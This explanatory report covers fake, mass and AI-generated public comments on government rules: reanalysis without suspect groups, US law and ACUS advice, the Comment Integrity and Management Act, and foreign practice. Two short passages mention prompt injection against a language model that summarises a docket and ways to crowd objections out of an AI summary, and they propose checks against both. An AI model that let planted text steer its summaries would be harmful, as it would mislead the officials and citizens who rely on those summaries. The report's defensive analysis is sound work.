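The strongest objection is that nobody has been consulted. A consultation gives people a chance to influence a decision and challenge the reasons for it, and even an accurate forecast of their answers would not do that. If a government presented simulated answers as public opinion, it would be producing synthetic submissions itself. Arbel suggests more modest uses, such as testing whether people would understand a notice before an agency publishes it. A simulation could also help an agency find confusing questions in a draft consultation, as long as real people then answered the consultation.

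### Rerunning the analysis without a suspect group

An agency that already has a suspicious docket can't redesign the consultation, but it can repeat the analysis without one group of submissions at a time and publish how much the findings change. Zaghouani's method for tracing clauses applies the same idea to individual sources. This is useful because, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks* (2025) explains, a network can appear to reach a consensus that depends heavily on one group.

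Imagine that a city receives 1,200 submissions on a plan to close its main shopping street to cars. Officials sort them by how they arrived:

| Group | Submissions | In favour | Mention harm to shops | Mention cleaner air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known campaign | 600 | 360 | 120 | 240 |
| Cycling charity's form letter | 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Emails from one advocacy platform | 400 | 20 | 380 | 10 |
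| Burst of short web forms overnight | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They then repeat the count:

| Left out | Support | Most common theme |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | Harm to shops (42%) |
| Cycling charity's letter | 36% | Harm to shops (48%) |
| Platform emails | 64% | Cleaner air (49%) |
| Overnight burst | 46% | Harm to shops (43%) |
| All three | 60% | Cleaner air (40%) |

The overnight burst looks the most suspicious but hardly affects the result. The platform emails determine whether the plan appears to have majority support and which theme comes first. The city should therefore focus on checking those emails, for example by calling a random sample of the people named on them.

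The table doesn't show that the emails are fake. The platform may have helped 400 shopkeepers and customers who really oppose the plan. Publishing both results while officials investigate lets readers see what depends on whether the emails are genuine, without silently counting or discarding anyone.

Officials should define the groups from traces such as arrival time and sending address before they look at what each group wants. Otherwise they could keep regrouping the submissions until they got the answer they preferred. They should apply the same test to campaigns on both sides, because both may contain fakes, as they did in the net neutrality docket. They should also try leaving out several groups at once.

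Removing any 400 of the 1,200 submissions will change the figures a little, so the city also needs to compare the result with a random removal. Leaving out 400 at random would typically move support by about one percentage point, while leaving out the platform emails moves it by almost 20.

A language model's summary can vary between runs on identical material, so officials could generate several summaries of the full docket and several without the suspect group, then look for consistent differences. Counting the stances separately, as a check against prompt injection, would also show whether removing the group changed the summaries more than the counts.

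The extra cost should be small. Repeating a tally costs almost nothing. Zaghouani estimates that total model fees for a system that also tests individual sources would be about $80 with 5,000 participants and $800 with 50,000, though staff would need many hours to review the results.

A careful attacker can still avoid the test by sending fake submissions slowly, through many addresses and with different arguments, so that officials don't know which ones to leave out. Officials could instead report how many undetected fakes it would take to reverse the main finding. In the city's docket, if they counted only the 600 submissions with no known campaign, 121 more opponents would be enough to end the 60% majority.

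## What may an agency lawfully do with suspect comments?

A US agency may group copies of a comment, label them, separate suspected fakes from other comments and remove a forged name from the public record. It has much less freedom to ignore a comment's arguments, because the law requires it to address significant points no matter who raises them, though it doesn't have to count how many people agree.

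### Arguments and head counts

The Administrative Procedure Act gives "interested persons" a chance to submit "data, views, or arguments" on a proposed rule. The agency must consider the relevant material and publish a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. According to ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, courts also expect the agency to answer significant comments. Roughly, a comment is significant if it makes a point that, if true, would give the agency a reason to change the rule. If the agency overlooks a significant comment, a court can reject the rule. But the Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, according to Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments as federal officials.

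In principle, this removes much of the incentive for flooding. If 10,000 letters say that heat pumps fail in cold weather, the agency needs to give one good answer to that argument, and it can do so without first checking whether the 10,000 senders exist.

The duty can extend to a sound argument submitted under a false name. ACUS expects that agencies will sometimes rely on a comment they know to be computer-generated or falsely attributed. It advises them to disclose this when they publish the final rule and, where the name is false, to put an anonymised version in the docket. Relying on such a comment makes sense when it contains an engineering calculation, which anyone can check, but less so when it contains testimony, which has no value if the witness is invented.

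As with a list of arguments, an attacker can respond by inventing new points instead of repeating old ones, and the agency has to consider each new one. If an official needs half a day to check an objection, 240 plausible ones would take 120 working days, or nearly six months. If the official misses a serious point, that may later help the attacker in court.

### Should numbers count for nothing?

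In its 2021 recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, ACUS deliberately left open how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments. Three of its senior fellows then filed separate statements, two of which take nearly opposite positions.

Richard Pierce blamed all three kinds of comment on the public's "mistaken" belief that rulemaking is a plebiscite. In his view, comments that only state support or opposition have no value to an agency, and their number isn't a reliable measure of public opinion. He wanted ACUS to consider discouraging them.

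Nina Mendelson agrees that rulemaking is not a vote but argues that people's views can still be relevant. Whether a species is endangered doesn't depend on how much the public likes it, but under many statutes agencies weigh competing values, such as recreation and mining on public land. Her best example is a Coast Guard plan for live-fire training zones in the Great Lakes in the early 2000s. The agency thought the plan was justified and low-risk but eventually abandoned it. Mendelson says serious consultation would have revealed the public's resistance in advance.

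A flood of fake comments can imitate that kind of resistance, so Mendelson's position leaves an agency more vulnerable to manipulation than Pierce's. But she describes a large volume of comments as a possible "yellow flag", a reason to contact the communities concerned and find out how strongly they feel, and doesn't propose that agencies decide by the number of comments. Contacting those communities would also be a good test for astroturfing, because officials would have trouble finding the angry residents if the comments were fake.

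The third fellow, Randolph May, pointed out that both sides in the net neutrality dispute must have believed that the number of comments mattered, or they would not have worked so hard to produce so many. May, who had filed comments in every such proceeding for 15 years, recalled that the 2017 flood often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made it almost impossible to search for comments with useful information. A flood can therefore do damage even at an agency that ignores the totals.

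Steve Balla of George Washington University, who co-wrote the report behind the ACUS recommendation, said in Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023) that in practice agencies primarily look for new information when they read comments. His remark isn't evidence of how often a campaign has changed a rule, and a campaign may also be aimed at Congress or the press.

### Official advice since 2021

ACUS treats the three kinds of comment differently:

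| Kind of comment | What ACUS advises agencies to do |
|---|---|
| Mass | Group copies with software. Consider posting one example, but include every copy in any published total. |
| Computer-generated | Flag these comments, or display or store them separately, and note this in the docket. |
| Falsely attributed | Let people report misuse of their names, even after the deadline, and ask for the comment's removal or anonymisation. |

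ACUS defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes from software instead of a human. That was a reasonable way to identify bots in 2021, before ChatGPT. Today the definition might also cover a tenant's comment if she gave a chatbot one sentence about her damp flat and submitted the letter it wrote.

The White House took up the subject again in 2024. Richard Revesz then led the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which oversees federal rulemaking. He acknowledged that generative AI might help newcomers draft comments, but saw the danger in combining it with mass submission. His office was working with the managers of Regulations.gov on further checks when comments are submitted. It had also set up an informal working group in which staff from many agencies shared advice, including on false attribution.

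Revesz reported that one agency had used software to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. Reading those at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours. If a language model had reworded every copy, the software might not have removed any, and reading all 300,000 would have taken 10,000 hours, or more than five years of one official's time.

ACUS has begun a new study of how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including with AI. It published a request for public comments on 26 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 December, according to PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026). Members would consider recommendations at a meeting in December 2027 or June 2028, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026).

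### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

In July 2026, Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced H.R. 9643, a bill on suspect comments titled the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It repeats, nearly word for word, the committee version of an earlier bill, H.R. 7528, in the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024).

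Under H.R. 9643, agencies would have to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment. The bill then treats two kinds of comment differently:

| | Mass comment | Computer-generated comment |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Part of an organised submission of many identical or "substantively identical" comments from different signatories | A comment whose substance comes mainly from software, including AI |
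| Public label | Required, where the agency can reasonably identify it | Not required |
| Consideration by the agency | The bill leaves existing duties unchanged | Each agency must write a policy |

The labels would therefore go on lawful campaigns, not on AI-written comments. The bill also has no provision for malattributed comments, although they caused most of the known harm to individuals in the net neutrality case. A contractor who hired people to paste in letters under stolen names could pass the human check, and the agency might then label the letters as a mass campaign.

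The bill would not let agencies ignore mass comments, which it describes as "a vital part of the regulatory process". It does not protect computer-generated comments in the same way, so an agency might adopt a policy of disregarding them. That policy could still be challenged, because the bill amends the E-Government Act and leaves in place the Administrative Procedure Act's duty to consider relevant material. An agency would therefore be taking a legal risk if it disregarded a significant point because a chatbot had phrased it.

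As introduced, H.R. 9643 also let agencies post one sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies. The committee's chairman, James Comer, proposed removing that option in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026). His version doesn't forbid the practice, which ACUS had endorsed and some agencies already follow. But it would no longer expressly permit agencies to withhold copies that outsiders need for their checks.

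Higgins said that this year's bill includes "considerations for AI", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). The 2024 committee version already mentioned AI in the same words. He also said he had made changes to address the Democratic minority's concerns, but the changes evidently weren't enough. The committee approved the amended bill 24 to 19 on 22 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), and Legis1 reports that only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats against.

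The earlier bill got further. The House passed it in May 2024, as The Lobby's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) records. A Senate committee sent it to the full Senate with amendments that December, according to FastDemocracy's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), but it lapsed without a vote there. H.R. 9643 appears to have made no progress since July, and it will also lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

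Any version of the bill would keep a useful provision giving the Government Accountability Office two years to report how common computer-generated comments are, what effect they have, and how common they are likely to be five years later.

### When AI reads the comments

Texifter, which sells software for analysing comments, quotes earlier ACUS advice that agencies must by law consider all comments but need not have someone read each identical or nearly identical one. It is less clear whether an agency has considered a unique 12-page letter if only a language model has processed it.

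Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Agencies must show reasoned decision-making, but Hans van Oostrom of the University of Florida told Bloomberg that people generally can't understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports similar worries that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend.

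The model's opacity may be less of a legal problem than it seems. Courts mainly review an agency's stated reasons and the record behind them, and they don't usually investigate even a human official's thought process. If software sorts the comments and officials then read them and write the replies, the agency can defend those replies on their merits.

The larger risk is that a significant point never reaches the officials. The British transport ministry's tool missed about a quarter of the themes in its blind test. If a tool did the same with a US docket that contained 40 significant points, ten could go unanswered. The companies and charities that raised those points would notice that the final rule didn't address them, and some could challenge it in court.

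An attacker who wants a rule to fail in court might succeed by crowding one serious objection out of the list that officials read, so that the agency never answers it. This could work even if the AI's summary isn't hostile to the rule.

Even when a court upholds a rule, people may feel ignored. Corcoran (2023), in a law journal article, identifies four functions of notice and comment: accuracy, accountability and judicial review, democratic legitimacy, and "the right to be taken seriously". He compares AI processing to cost-benefit analysis and argues that both trade some democratic legitimacy for practical gains. Software may help officials find the one useful measurement among 50,000 letters, but that is unlikely to comfort someone who described her own illness and later learns that no person read her letter.

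Good records would help with the legal problem and, to some extent, the human one. According to Public Citizen, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) has suggested that agencies might prioritize transparency so that others can review their AI-based decisions. For public comments, a useful record would include the model's version, its instructions, the labels it gave each comment, and a list of any comments the agency set aside. A court or a commenter could then trace what happened to a particular comment.

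### Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom

Japanese authorities used a blunter method during consultations on energy strategy, blocking some internet addresses, according to Schmitz and colleagues. Blocking is quick, but it stops comments before anyone can read them. It can also shut out honest people who share a blocked address, while an attacker can switch to another, as Max Weiss's script did.

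German authorities, which dismissed some environmental comments in batches, have long had a legal procedure for identical submissions. Under section 17 of the Administrative Procedure Act, when more than 50 people sign a list or send copies of the same text, one named signatory represents the rest. The authority may disregard copies that don't clearly name a representative, but it must first announce publicly that it intends to, which gives campaigners a chance to comply. The rule covers only identical texts, so it offers little help against 5,000 paraphrases of one comment.

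The British health department excluded the vaping responses that it attributed to bots. English courts expect public bodies to conscientiously take the results of a consultation into account, a principle from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. Leaving out forms that nobody meant to send is consistent with that principle. But a respondent wrongly classed as a bot would have had no practical way to find out, because the department announced only a total and a brief explanation.

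Schmitz and colleagues divide such responses into those that suppress demand, such as fees and limits on submissions, and those that increase the government's capacity to handle it. Suppressing demand is much faster but often makes access less equal. Australia, for example, has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests because of a wave of AI-generated requests. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments clarify in advance which defensive measures are legal. Otherwise, an agency will have to settle that question during a flood of comments.

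### Can the sender be punished?

ACUS notes that falsely attributing comments may lead to prosecution under state or federal criminal law. In the net neutrality case, six marketing firms paid penalties in settlements with New York's attorney general. The law is less clear on other kinds of fake comments.

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, which roughly means a false statement that could influence a decision. A defendant might argue that a false name on the ten-thousandth copy of a letter could not influence an agency that isn't supposed to count copies. That argument would be much weaker for someone who invented a doctor with clinical evidence, since agencies are supposed to act on evidence.

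California law prohibits credibly impersonating a real person online without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. It could cover an email sent to a regulator in a resident's name, if a prosecutor could prove one of those purposes. It doesn't cover invented people, such as the Californian student's commenters.

California's bot disclosure law sounds more relevant than it is. As enacted in 2018, it forbids people to use a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only under certain conditions:

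- The purpose must be to encourage a commercial sale or influence a vote in an election. A vote by an air district's board on gas heaters is neither.
- A bot is an automated online account whose actions are almost entirely not the result of a person. A resident who approves an AI-written email and clicks "send" doesn't fit that description.
- The communication must take place on a public-facing website or application, which may not include an email to an official.

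The law would therefore probably not cover most AI-assisted emails to a regulator, even if a platform had written every word. California's September 2026 law on AI and false submissions fits forged emails much better. It still doesn't cover forgery done without AI, but a general ban on filing comments in people's names without their consent would.

### Filters as a way to discard opposition

An agency that can remove fake comments can also use that power to remove unwelcome ones. An official who dislikes the response to a proposal could call it orchestrated, choose a strict similarity threshold and report only the comments that remain. This can happen without bad faith, because people tend to look harder for fraud in results they dislike.

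H.R. 9643 would have the White House budget office, OMB, advise agencies on how to identify mass comments. This would create a conflict of interest because OMB also writes its own rules, so it would be advising on filters that affect how its own critics are counted. For example, most of the early comments on OMB's 2026 research grants proposal opposed it. There is no evidence that OMB has filtered comments improperly.

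A rule that treats both sides alike can still affect them very unequally. Discarding every form letter would have removed most of the early comments that supported OMB's proposal but few of those against it. In another docket, it might remove most of the opponents' comments. Mendelson adds that companies hire lawyers to draft their comments, and nobody doubts that the views are the company's own. She argues that agencies should treat individuals the same way when they borrow a group's wording. An agency that ignored such letters would increase industry's existing advantage.

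ACUS proposes that agencies publish their policies on suspect comments and note in the docket when they flag or remove any. Agencies may also notify the sender, which gives a real person the chance to object. When they post only one copy of a letter that many people sent, they should explain how people can confirm that their own comments arrived, and consider giving the public access to the full set.

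These measures would be stronger if the staff who apply the filter were not the ones who wrote the rule. Agencies should also store suspect comments separately instead of deleting them, so that a court can examine them later.

Leaving a comment out of a percentage is also a much smaller step than refusing to read it. The excluded vaping responses contained no arguments, so none were lost. If they had been differently worded letters to a US agency, the agency could have left them out of every total but would still have needed to search them for any points it had to answer.
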